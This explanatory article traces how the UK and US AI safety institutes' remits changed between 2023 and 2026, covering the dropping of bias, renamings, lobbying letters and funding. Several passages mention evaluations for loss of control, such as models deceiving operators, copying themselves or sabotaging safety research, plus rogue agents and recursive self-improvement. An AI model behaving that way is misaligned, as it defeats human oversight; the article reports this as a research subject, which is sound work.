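# Civil society advocacy on the scope of government AI safety institutes

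## What are AI safety institutes, and who argues over their remit?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches the risks they pose. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023, Japan set up a third in February 2024, and by autumn 2024 seven jurisdictions had such a body. The institutes mainly study frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time.

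An AI safety institute's remit is the subjects its government assigns it to study and the tasks it must carry out. People disagree about how broad that remit should be. A narrow remit covers only severe dangers, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and leaves everyday harms to others. A broad one also includes discrimination, loss of privacy and misinformation.

The UK and US institutes have been renamed as the politics changed. The UK institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The US institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

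### What an institute does

Most of the institutes' work is evaluation, which means structured testing of what a model can do, how it behaves or how it affects people. By May 2024 the UK institute was testing whether models could help with a cyberattack, supply expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, or carry out chains of actions on their own, and whether users could bypass their safeguards through prompting. Evaluation before a model's public release is called pre-deployment testing. It depends on voluntary access, which a company grants by agreement and may withdraw. The institutes also do research, such as on how to make evaluations more reliable or keep a model under control, and issue guidance, such as the US institute's 2024 draft on how developers should manage the risk of misuse.

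The fullest early description is *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), which compares the British, American and Japanese institutes and describes all three as safety-focused, governmental and technical. They were safety-focused in that none was in charge of AI policy in general. Being part of government helped them get sensitive information from other agencies, and probably also helped them deal with companies, which had reason to cooperate if the alternative was tougher rules. Their technical hires included Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, at the US institute, and Geoffrey Irving, another well-known safety researcher, at the British one.

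None of the three had regulatory powers. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) stated in the founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), that the institute would not be a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. Such an institute has influence only through what it finds out and whom it tells, which is why people fight over the subjects it covers. If it does not test for a harm, ministers will not hear about that harm from it, and it has no enforcement arm to address the harm instead.

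Araujo and colleagues thought the lack of powers was mostly an advantage because it spared the institutes a lot of bureaucracy and kept them out of political trouble. In the US, the protection from political trouble has not lasted. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that the US institute got a new director in April 2026, lost that director within days, has since stopped publishing its research, and has no permanent head. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently started having the institute's staff report to it informally.

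The UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, has moved closer to the centre of government and has far more resources. It has over 100 technical staff, while the US institute had around a dozen people in total in 2024. In September 2026 its new vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the AI Taskforce, which drives the British government's overall AI strategy (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

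### Where a remit is written down

Governments have used five instruments to set a remit, and they differ a great deal in how easily someone can undo them.

The UK institute's founding document was a 2023 policy paper. Although the Secretary of State presented it to Parliament, it was an act of the executive, and Digital Policy Alert's *Established AI Safety Institute* classifies it as one. A department can replace such a paper by publishing another, and a new government is not bound by it. The paper was also deliberately flexible, as DSIT reserved the right to adjust the institute's activities within its "headline mission" of minimising surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid advances in AI. The present mission, on the AI Security Institute's official page, is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Either mission could cover racial bias or nerve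 agents, so the institute's scope depends on the lists beneath the mission statement, which are the easiest part to rewrite.

A minister can set an institute's remit even faster with a public statement, though the next minister can say something different. At the launch on 2 November 2023, ministers promised in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the institute would test models before and after release and explore "all the risks", including social harms. Governments can also change a remit by instruction, without a public statement. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the US institute to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. If the report is right, the institute lost one of its tasks through an order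 that nobody had to announce or defend. A head of government can also move the whole institute, as the British prime minister did in July 2026 when he transferred the UK institute from DSIT to the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* explains the move in a single sentence.

Whoever sets an institute's budget also narrows its remit, whether or not they mean to. In the US, Congress sets the budget; in the UK, the Treasury and the responsible department settle most of it, subject to Parliament's approval of the totals. The budget can change every year while the official description of the institute stays the same. The US institute had $10 million for 2024/25 and, according to the Associated Press, still gets that amount each year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. A body of that size cannot run serious programmes on biology, cyberattack,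 autonomous agents and discrimination at once, even if its founding documents permit them all.

Research agreements with outside partners also shape what gets studied. The main American example is the consortium of companies, universities and non-profits that NIST formed alongside its institute. In late May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and shifted its focus to innovation and adoption. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that existing members, about 280 at the peak, would have to sign an amendment accepting the changes. NIST drafted the new terms, and a member who disliked them could presumably do little except leave. It is hard to judge how much the partners lost, because NIST had never published the consortium's meetings or results.

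One of the six new task groups still has "bias" in its title. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* describes the group's work as a project with a US intelligence research agency to support intelligence analysts who use language models, on problems such as misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and flawed reasoning. Little of that work concerns bias as a civil-rights lawyer would understand it. Agreements can also widen an institute's work. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes research on "societal resilience" as well as the testing of high-risk capabilities.

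The last instrument is a statute, which is the slowest to obtain because a legislature has to pass it, but also the most secure because the legislature has to pass another to undo it. The US institute started without one. In July 2024 the Federation of American Scientists (2024), a science-policy non-profit, joined Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, in a letter from 50 groups asking Congress to authorise the institute, meaning to write its existence and tasks into law. The EU AI Office does much of what an institute does, but it also regulates the EU's AI market under the EU AI Act. Because that task is set in legislation, no single minister can remove it by memo.

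### Societal harms, security risks and loss of control

The arguments over remits mostly use three classes of risk. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* lists them as societal harms, misuse risks and autonomy risks.

Societal harms are harms to people and groups from the ordinary use of AI, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, misinformation and effects on work. They can occur without anyone intending them. DSIT's founding paper mentions chatbots that had encouraged harmful actions or given biased advice. A milder case is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In April 2026 the UK institute published a paper showing that a user's phrasing affects how sycophantic the model is. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medical symptom or a legal claim may therefore get a worse answer because of how they worded the question.

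Security risks come from people who use AI to do serious damage, for instance by building weapons, breaking into computer systems or committing major crimes. The institutes have their most concrete results in this area. In spring 2026, the UK institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish.

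Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways that people cannot stop or correct. Evaluators look for early signs, such as a model that deceives its operators, copies itself to other machines or adapts when someone tries to intervene. In April 2026 the UK institute reported on tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research, which would be worrying if laboratories rely on models to help with that research.

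The classes overlap. DSIT put persuasion on its 2023 list twice, once among the capabilities that malicious actors could exploit and once among the effects on society. The UK institute has since carried out a study of how well chatbots change people's minds, published in *Science*, which could fall under either heading. So a government that limits its institute to security rules out only the work on societal harms that nobody can describe as a threat to security, such as work on discrimination.

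### Who wants what

Civil society organisations are non-governmental, non-profit bodies such as rights groups, research charities, campaigns, unions and think tanks. Trade associations, which speak for companies, are a separate category. Civil society has no single position on what the institutes should do. More than forty organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and Pause AI, have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI. That shared aim is too general to determine what an institute should test.

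Civil-rights and digital-rights groups focus on the people AI systems already affect, such as job applicants or benefit claimants. They want a broad remit that includes discrimination and privacy, and they want someone to examine systems as people actually use them. Araujo and colleagues summarise a similar critique from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. According to this critique, developers can game laboratory tests, the tests cover bias and fairness poorly, and examining a model in isolation reveals little about its effects in a hospital or a welfare office. Democracy groups with similar worries have pressed for disclosure. Protect Democracy Project sued for documents on the US government's voluntary framework for testing frontier models. The White House finalised the framework in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing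 AI models remains hidden* appeared the following month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials reached an agreement with the group in September and then declined to hand over key documents.

Groups concerned with catastrophic risk, among them the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI, care most about weapons and loss of control over AI. They need an institute to have early and deep access to the most capable models, and some want it to have binding powers. They have no particular reason to oppose work on discrimination, but they worry that an institute that takes on every harm from AI may do the hardest part of its work badly, because specialists who can test a model for signs of deception are scarce.

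Some policy groups work in coalition with industry, and their first concern is that the institute exists and is funded. The 2024 letter to Congress is typical. Its signatories argued that an institute with a legal basis would give companies of all sizes a say in standards and speed up AI adoption, because businesses hold back from tools whose risks they cannot judge. They made a case for voluntary standards but said little about which harms the institute should address, which may be why 50 groups signed. Companies also make similar requests themselves. By August 2026, OpenAI had asked policymakers for more funding and support for the US institute. The Federation of American Scientists has recently put more emphasis on independence, and one of its programme managers told Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such posts.

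Conservatives objected to a broad remit before the current conservative groups joined the debate. The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) cites the 2024 Republican platform, which promised to repeal President Biden's order on AI for hindering innovation and imposing "radical left-wing ideas" on the technology. The conservative and faith groups that entered in 2026 have other concerns. The Institute for Family Studies and several religious bodies endorsed the declaration because of its position on human control of AI, alongside trade unions and groups that want to halt frontier development. That principle fits an institute that studies loss of control and one that studies what chatbots do to children equally well, so these groups could end up on either side of the argument about remits. They have a channel to the government through the Super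 Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced in October 2026 to coordinate federal policy. He listed "Public Interest Groups" and "Religious Organizations" among those it would deal with, according to the text in RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026).

Free-market think tanks doubt that government should set limits on AI at all. They argue that safety work slows companies down, and that the US cannot risk that while it competes with China. They would accept an institute that helps firms measure and sell their products, but they distrust one whose findings might become rules. Araujo and colleagues report this criticism mainly from American interest groups, and cite the Heritage Foundation on the rivalry with China. Their response to both these critics and those who want more work on bias is that an institute cannot cover everything,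 but it can publish the order in which it takes up subjects and explain why.

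## How did the UK institute come to drop bias from its remit?

The UK institute's remit originally included bias. Ministers removed it fifteen months later, when they gave the institute its present name. They did not need Parliament's consent, because the remit was set out only in a policy paper and a press release. The institute had done little work on bias by then, so the decision probably affected what outsiders could ask of it more than its staff's daily work.

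### The promise made at Bletchley

The idea for the institute came out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalls them warning that the technology was improving faster and faster, at a pace that had surprised even them, and that it would affect the state, the labour market and national security. He announced the institute that November at Bletchley Park, where he was hosting a summit of world leaders on AI safety.

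In its launch announcement, the government promised that the institute would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the unlikely but extreme possibility of humanity losing control of AI completely. DSIT's founding paper divided the planned evaluations into four groups: capabilities that malicious actors could exploit, societal impacts, the security of the AI systems themselves, and loss of control. The societal impacts it listed were privacy harms, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy.

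The government was under some pressure to include these subjects. Days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter to Sunak, coordinated by the Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data. They called the summit a missed opportunity and complained that it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. The few civil society organisations that attended the Bletchley summit issued a joint statement afterwards, asking governments to prioritise regulating harms that were already well established.

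The participants were asking for regulation, but the new institute had no power to regulate. Even a large research programme on biased hiring software would have given them evidence to use elsewhere without requiring any employer to change. The founding wording therefore only partly addressed their concern. But if a group saw no work on discrimination from the institute, it could point to the prime minister's announcement and ask ministers why.

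### The renaming of February 2025

Sunak's party lost the election of July 2024. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the new Labour government, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He also announced a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes that AI makes easier, including the production of child sexual abuse images. In the press release, the government stated that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which it had no need to say if it only wanted to stress security.

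Ten days later Kyle set out his reasons to Parliament twice, in slightly different terms. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", where "such as" leaves the list of excluded subjects open. In a written ministerial statement the same day, titled AI Security Institute, he used the present tense, saying that the new name better reflects the priorities the staff "have always focussed on" and that their work does not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination".

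Kyle presented the decision to the committee as a change that would match public expectations, and to the House as how things had always been. He cited no evidence about what the public expected. The two versions also exclude different work. An institute that does not focus on bias would have little reason to test whether a model ranks two equally qualified job applicants differently, while one that does not decide what counts as discrimination could still run that test, because British law already defines discrimination and the testers would only be applying it.

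Kyle's pairing of bias with freedom of speech may explain part of the confusion. Together, the two terms suggest a government body that judges whether a chatbot's opinions are acceptable, and few people want national security testers to do that. Civil-rights groups mostly use "bias" to mean something else, such as software that rejects a benefit claim because of the claimant's birthplace. Kyle's wording put both concerns outside the institute's focus.

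In both documents he pointed to other government work on bias, naming the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and his department's work on AI assurance, or methods of checking that an AI system is fit for its use. The Challenge was a grant competition that had given four projects roughly half a million pounds in total. Its winners built tools for particular settings, and none had the institute's access to unreleased models.

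Neither document mentions misinformation. Ministers had named it alongside bias in 2023, but in 2025 they neither kept it nor ruled it out. Loss of control stayed in the remit after the institute was renamed, so "security" covered more than threats from spies and criminals. Kyle cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility that risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

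Kyle widened the institute's remit in one respect, instructing it to take a leading role in testing models, open or closed, wherever they came from. He wrote that US companies had led the way in taking security risks seriously, but that the government needed to scrutinise all models. He did not single out a country, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model the month before, showing that a lab outside the voluntary agreements could come close to the frontier.

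Many observers suspected a different motive, which was to avoid friction with Washington. Three days before the Munich announcement, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which called for inclusive and sustainable AI. At that summit the US vice-president, JD Vance, had attacked heavy regulation of AI and insisted that American AI would stay free of ideological bias. A British institute that studied bias could easily have irritated Washington, and the new name removed that problem. The timing fits this explanation but is only circumstantial evidence for it. The change also suited a government that had just made AI central to its plan for economic growth. Kyle argued that the country could not seize the opportunities of AI without dealing with its risks, and this was easier to argue with a short list of risks that voters already feared.

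### What the critics objected to

Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly removed bias from the UK institute's scope. The previous government had promised to use the UK institute to address a range of harms to people and society, and it was unclear to him whether the new government had any plan to address them elsewhere. His objection would be much weaker if another body took on the work with comparable staff and access.

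Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, was more worried about Britain's reputation. Andrew Dudfield, its head of AI, saw the change as another downgrading of ethics in AI development, after the government's refusal to sign in Paris, and thought it would weaken the country's claim to lead the international debate. He said the government did not have to choose between security and transparency, because the public would need both to trust AI. Full Fact also had a direct interest in misinformation, which Kyle had not addressed.

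AI Now, a research institute in New York, disputed the idea of security itself. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, and two co-authors had argued that governments focus on a narrow and hypothetical danger, the use of AI to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They thought this focus drew attention away from existing military uses, such as surveillance and target selection, where errors can kill civilians. On their account, a security institute that tests whether a chatbot can help a terrorist still misses a large part of security. Restoring bias to the institute's remit would not address that objection.

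These positions lead to different requests. Addressing Birtwistle's concern would require somebody in government to take responsibility for the neglected harms. Dudfield's would require a public commitment to transparency, and Khlaaf's would require scrutiny of what armed forces and their suppliers do with commercial models. A minister could have met any one of these requests without addressing the other two, which is one reason the criticism, although prompt, put little combined pressure on Kyle.

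### Did the work change?

When he announced the new name, Kyle also claimed that the institute's work "won't change". The institute's lists of research areas allow a rough check of that claim. In February 2024 it named four areas for evaluation: misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. Its first test results, published that May, covered every area except societal impacts.

The institute had done some work on the subject. In February 2024 the Guardian reported its early findings, which included examples of racial bias in image generators and a language model that could produce convincing fake personas for spreading disinformation. Later that year the institute opened a grant programme for outside researchers on protecting society from AI risks such as deepfakes and misinformation. This work was small compared with its testing for weapons and cyberattack risks, and none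 of it amounted to a standing programme on discrimination.

In May 2025, after the renaming, the institute published a research agenda. It listed cyber misuse, the misuse of chemistry and biology, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence, alongside technical research on safeguards and on keeping models under control. Most of the 2024 programme was still recognisable, though criminal misuse was new. Two headings replaced "societal impacts" and covered some of the same topics. Societal resilience dealt with how society copes when many people and institutions come to rely on AI, and human influence dealt with how models change what people believe and do.

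Kyle was therefore mostly right about the work but less so about the remit. The staff continued much of their earlier work, including some research that few people would call security. But the government had withdrawn its promise to study bias before the institute had done so on any scale. It is impossible to know whether the institute would have done so under its old name. In 2024 it was still hiring and building its methods, and it might have started a programme on discrimination later.

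The table sets five harms against the wording of 2023 and that of February 2025.

| Harm | 2023 wording | 2025 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Help with building weapons | Inside the remit, as a capability that malicious actors could exploit | Inside; chemical and biological weapons come first among Kyle's examples |
| Cyberattack | Inside, on the same ground | Inside, by name |
| Child abuse imagery | Inside the promise to explore "all the risks", but not one of the examples in it | Inside, with a dedicated criminal misuse team |
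| Biased hiring | Inside; the launch announcement named bias and the founding paper systemic discrimination | Outside the institute's focus |
| Election misinformation | Inside; the launch announcement named misinformation and the founding paper effects on democracy | Unclear: arguably outside as a matter of free speech, arguably inside if a hostile state is responsible |

The 2025 change brought AI-generated child abuse imagery into the institute's remit and took biased hiring out, although AI already harms identifiable people in both ways. Making abuse images is a crime, and the Home Office wants to catch the people who do it. A recruiter whose software marks down older applicants commits no crime and may not know that it does so. The 2025 wording therefore still allowed for present harms that somebody intends, so it is misleading to describe the renaming simply as a turn from present harms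 to future ones.

### Money, and a letter to the prime minister

The institute's importance grew quickly in the second half of 2026, and ministers gave security as the reason each time they added to its work. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with leading developers and the US government. Developers do not have to cooperate, and AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The institute was also working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how the state should respond to an AI agent incident, which could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments normally plan for.

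On 24 October, the government promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing new systems, research and developing technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is around two years of the institute's existing budget, which is about $80 million a year judging by the comparison with its American counterpart in the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

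Recent events had strengthened the case for increasing the institute's funding. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* notes that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites while they protected them against flaws that AI models had found in PHP, a widely used programming language. Industry also wanted the institute to grow. The trade association techUK had asked for more funding for the institute in its pre-Budget submission, so it counted the increase as a win in *Budget Bytes* (2026).

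In the rest of the package, the government gave £165 million to a biosecurity initiative and £70 million to a centre for finding weaknesses in national infrastructure. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. The Treasury listed no item for bias or discrimination.

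The government counts AI's effects on work among the societal harms, but it chose a different body to study them. HM Treasury promised £23 million over three years to the AI Economics Institute, which studies how AI affects productivity, growth, jobs and living standards. Discrimination has no equivalent institute, but this is perhaps the most useful precedent for people who want it studied, because the government was willing to pay for research on a societal harm when a separate institute could do it and the security institute did not have to change its remit.

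On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. Their four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) concerned the pace of AI development and the chance that people could lose control of it. The next day Burnham read two passages from it aloud to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains a transcript of his exchange with Liam Byrne, an MP whose own committee had reported on AI safety two weeks earlier.

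In the first passage, the directors warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement. In the second, they said they were "highly uncertain" but believed that, on the current course, capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes the letter's judgement that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

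Burnham added that recursive self-improvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributes that phrase to the institute, but in Byrne's transcript it is the prime minister's own comment. The difference matters a little because the directors were more careful than he was about how near the danger might be.

Burnham then proposed four guardrails for an international agreement, which he hopes the G20 group of large economies will reach under Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives the official version. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and Burnham told the committee that these experts might work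 inside the labs. Finally, the public should be able to feel confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and "kept out of the hands of bad actors".

These are aims for a treaty-like agreement between countries. They do not change the institute's remit, but they do add to its tasks. Burnham asked the institute to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and offered its evaluators to companies and its expertise to other governments. If the standards cover only control and misuse, other countries may copy the institute's narrow remit along with its methods.

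Nothing in the official text suggests that the guardrails cover bias. Burnham's office did not mention bias, discrimination or misinformation, and it explained the fourth guardrail in terms of beneficial science and malicious users, without mentioning employers who use AI carelessly. Campaigners could still argue that a duty to tell the public about risks includes the risk of discrimination, and that a technology that turns people down for jobs because of their race is hardly a force for good.

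Some societal harms have nevertheless returned to the institute's research without a ministerial announcement. The headings of its 2025 research agenda were broad enough to include its study of chatbots' power to persuade and the 2026 paper on sycophancy. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute also reported that about a third of the people it surveyed in Britain had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year. Dependence on a chatbot is a harm of ordinary use and is hard to describe as a security risk. The institute can study it because its research agenda is broader than Kyle's wording, but a future minister could stop that work as easily as Kyle dropped bias. Bias has not returned to ministers' writing about the institute or to the headings of its research agenda.

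## How did the US institute's remit change between 2023 and 2026?

The US institute's original remit included discrimination and fake content, but the Commerce Department narrowed it to security and competition in June 2025. Congress took no part in either decision. Companies and civil society organisations had spent much of 2024 asking Congress to write the institute into law, without success. The American case is therefore a fair test of what happens to a remit that depends on whoever runs the government. The institute and most of its testing work survived.

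### Founded by announcement

Kamala Harris, then vice-president, announced the institute in London on 1 November 2023, a day before Rishi Sunak launched the British one. The Commerce Department placed it inside NIST, an agency that develops measurement methods and standards but does not enforce them. The institute's first job was to help carry out the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed on 30 October.

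The White House gave the institute a broad remit. According to its launch fact sheet, the institute would write standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models. It would also produce technical guidance for regulators on labelling AI-generated content, protecting privacy, and finding and reducing harmful algorithmic discrimination. A civil-rights agency, for example, could in principle have used a NIST method to measure bias in hiring software. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, lists similar first tasks, including creating test environments where researchers could evaluate emerging risks and "address known impacts".

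NIST set up the institute's consortium in February 2024. Longterm Wiki, an unsigned reference site, puts the consortium's membership at over 200, including advocacy organisations, companies, universities and government bodies. Members signed a cooperative research agreement that described the technical work they might contribute. This gave civil society organisations a formal place in the institute's work, on terms that NIST set.

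The institute's emphasis had begun to move towards security before Donald Trump returned to office. In October 2024 Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI that made the institute the government's main contact for developers on voluntary testing before and after a model's release. He asked for tests concerning cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models acting maliciously on their own, but only for guidance on societal risks such as harassment and impersonation. The institute's first joint tests with its British counterpart, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, covered biology, cyberattacks and software development. As in Britain, the institute had promised work on discrimination but had done little of it when the politics changed.

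### Three letters to Congress

Coalitions of companies, universities and non-profits wrote to Congress about the institute three times in 2024. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit that lobbies on emerging technology, helped lead all three letters.

| | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | ARI, BSA (a software trade association), the Center for AI Safety, the Federation of American Scientists, Public Knowledge | ARI and the Information Technology Industry Council | ARI and the Information Technology Industry Council |
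| Signatories | More than 80 | More than 45 | More than 60 |
| Sent to | Leaders of the appropriations committees | Leaders of the Senate Commerce and House Science committees | Party leaders in both chambers |
| Request | The full $48 million NIST had requested for AI work | A statutory basis for the institute | Passage of a law before the end of the year |

The coalition did not make bias or civil rights part of its case. The April letter's signatories write about responsible innovation and American leadership in the passages that the Federation of American Scientists (2024) published. *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024) quotes the July letter on voluntary standards that reduce the risk of adopting AI. The October letter, published in full by the software trade association SIIA (2024), is about innovation, competitiveness and national security.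 It describes an institute that would do research and test "the resilience and safety of AI systems" before their release. The words "bias", "discrimination" and "rights" do not appear in it.

The lists of signatories may partly explain this. The American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology all signed in April, when the signatories requested money for NIST's AI work in general. None of the four signed in July or October, when the signatories requested a law about the institute, though the organisers may not have asked them. Without them, the coalition had few members whose main concern was discrimination when it discussed what the law should say.

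Public Knowledge, a digital-rights group, signed all three letters, and its *Letter in Support of AI Safety Institute Authorization* also described an institute for research and testing. Google, Anthropic and the defence contractor Lockheed Martin were new signatories to the October letter, while the Future of Life Institute, which had signed the first two, did not sign it.

In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, the group's president, Brad Carson, called authorisation of the institute "the single most important AI policy lawmakers can pass" that year. The Center for AI Policy, which signed all three letters, argued that without a law the institute's scope "could shift or even be eliminated through simple department-level action", because an agency had created it by an administrative change. The Center also noted that the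 US had announced less funding for its institute than Britain, the EU, Canada or Singapore had for theirs.

The October signatories backed two bills. S. 4178, the Future of AI Innovation Act, came from Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and Todd Young, a Republican. The committee approved it on 31 July, two days after the coalition's second letter. At the same session it accepted an amendment from Ted Cruz, its senior Republican, to whom the coalition had addressed that letter along with three others. Cruz's text would have barred federal agencies from promoting the idea that AI should be designed equitably, so as to prevent disparate impacts on protected groups. (A disparate impact arises when a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than others.)

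Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, proposed the other bill, H.R. 9497, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. It would have renamed the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. They proposed this name without the word "safety" nine months before the Trump administration dropped the word.

Neither chamber voted on its bill before that Congress ended in January 2025, so both bills lapsed. For anyone who wanted a broad remit, this was a smaller loss than it looks, because S. 4178 as amended would have made work on discriminatory AI harder across the federal government, and a later president could not easily have reversed a statute. The October signatories asked the two chambers to agree on a final text and did not mention Cruz's amendment. Some of them may have expected negotiators to drop it.

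### What the Trump administration changed in 2025

On his first day in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, the main document the institute existed to carry out. The US delegation to the Paris AI summit that February included no one from the institute.

In March 2025, Will Knight reported in *Wired* that NIST had sent members of the institute's consortium a revised research agreement. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, along with references to authenticating content and labelling synthetic media. The old agreement had encouraged technical work on models that discriminate by gender, race, age or wealth, but NIST now asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". NIST did not announce the revision, so the public account of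 it depends on *Wired*'s comparison of the two documents.

The people best placed to object had good reason not to do so publicly. A researcher at one of the partner organisations, speaking anonymously, told Knight to expect unfair, discriminatory and unsafe AI. Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that had signed all three letters to Congress, spoke under her own name. She thought that the changes came more or less straight from the White House and that the institute had probably needed to rewrite its plans to survive. If she was right, the partners had to choose between an institute without fairness research and no institute.

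On 27 May 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told an awards ceremony that people wanted somewhere to find out whether a model was safe, and that the government would provide this without regulating, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Two days later Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the planned name still included "safety" and that a draft press release left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. On 3 June Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

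FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* quotes a statement in which Lutnick complained that people had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He added that the renamed body would evaluate and enhance American innovation and keep commercial systems "secure to our national security standards". The institute had never had the power to regulate anyone, so the complaint about regulation hardly applies to it. His mention of censorship is part of a wider argument over research on bias and misinformation.

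The department issued a list of tasks with the new name. NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers that the institute would be industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. It would write security guidelines, help companies develop voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. The evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The institute would also examine foreign AI systems for backdoors (hidden access routes) and malign influence, and represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

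The list omitted guidance for regulators on discrimination and privacy, which the White House had promised in 2023, and the authentication of AI-generated content. Peter Kyle had explicitly told Parliament that the British institute would not focus on bias, which gave his critics a statement to attack, but Lutnick's department left the subject out without comment. The list also omitted loss of control, which Kyle had kept, and the word "demonstrable" seems to discourage work on dangers that have not yet appeared.

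Observers disagreed about how much had changed. FedScoop judged the institute's main role to be "more or less the same", while Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* described a sharp ideological break with the earlier body. Both can be right, because FedScoop was looking at the testing and Investing News Network at the administration's stated purposes. ARI welcomed the outcome. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, its spokesman Chris MacKenzie presented it as the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name, and credited support from both parties, industry and the public. ARI's view was reasonable, since what survived was close to what its letters had asked for, but a civil-rights group would have had much less to welcome.

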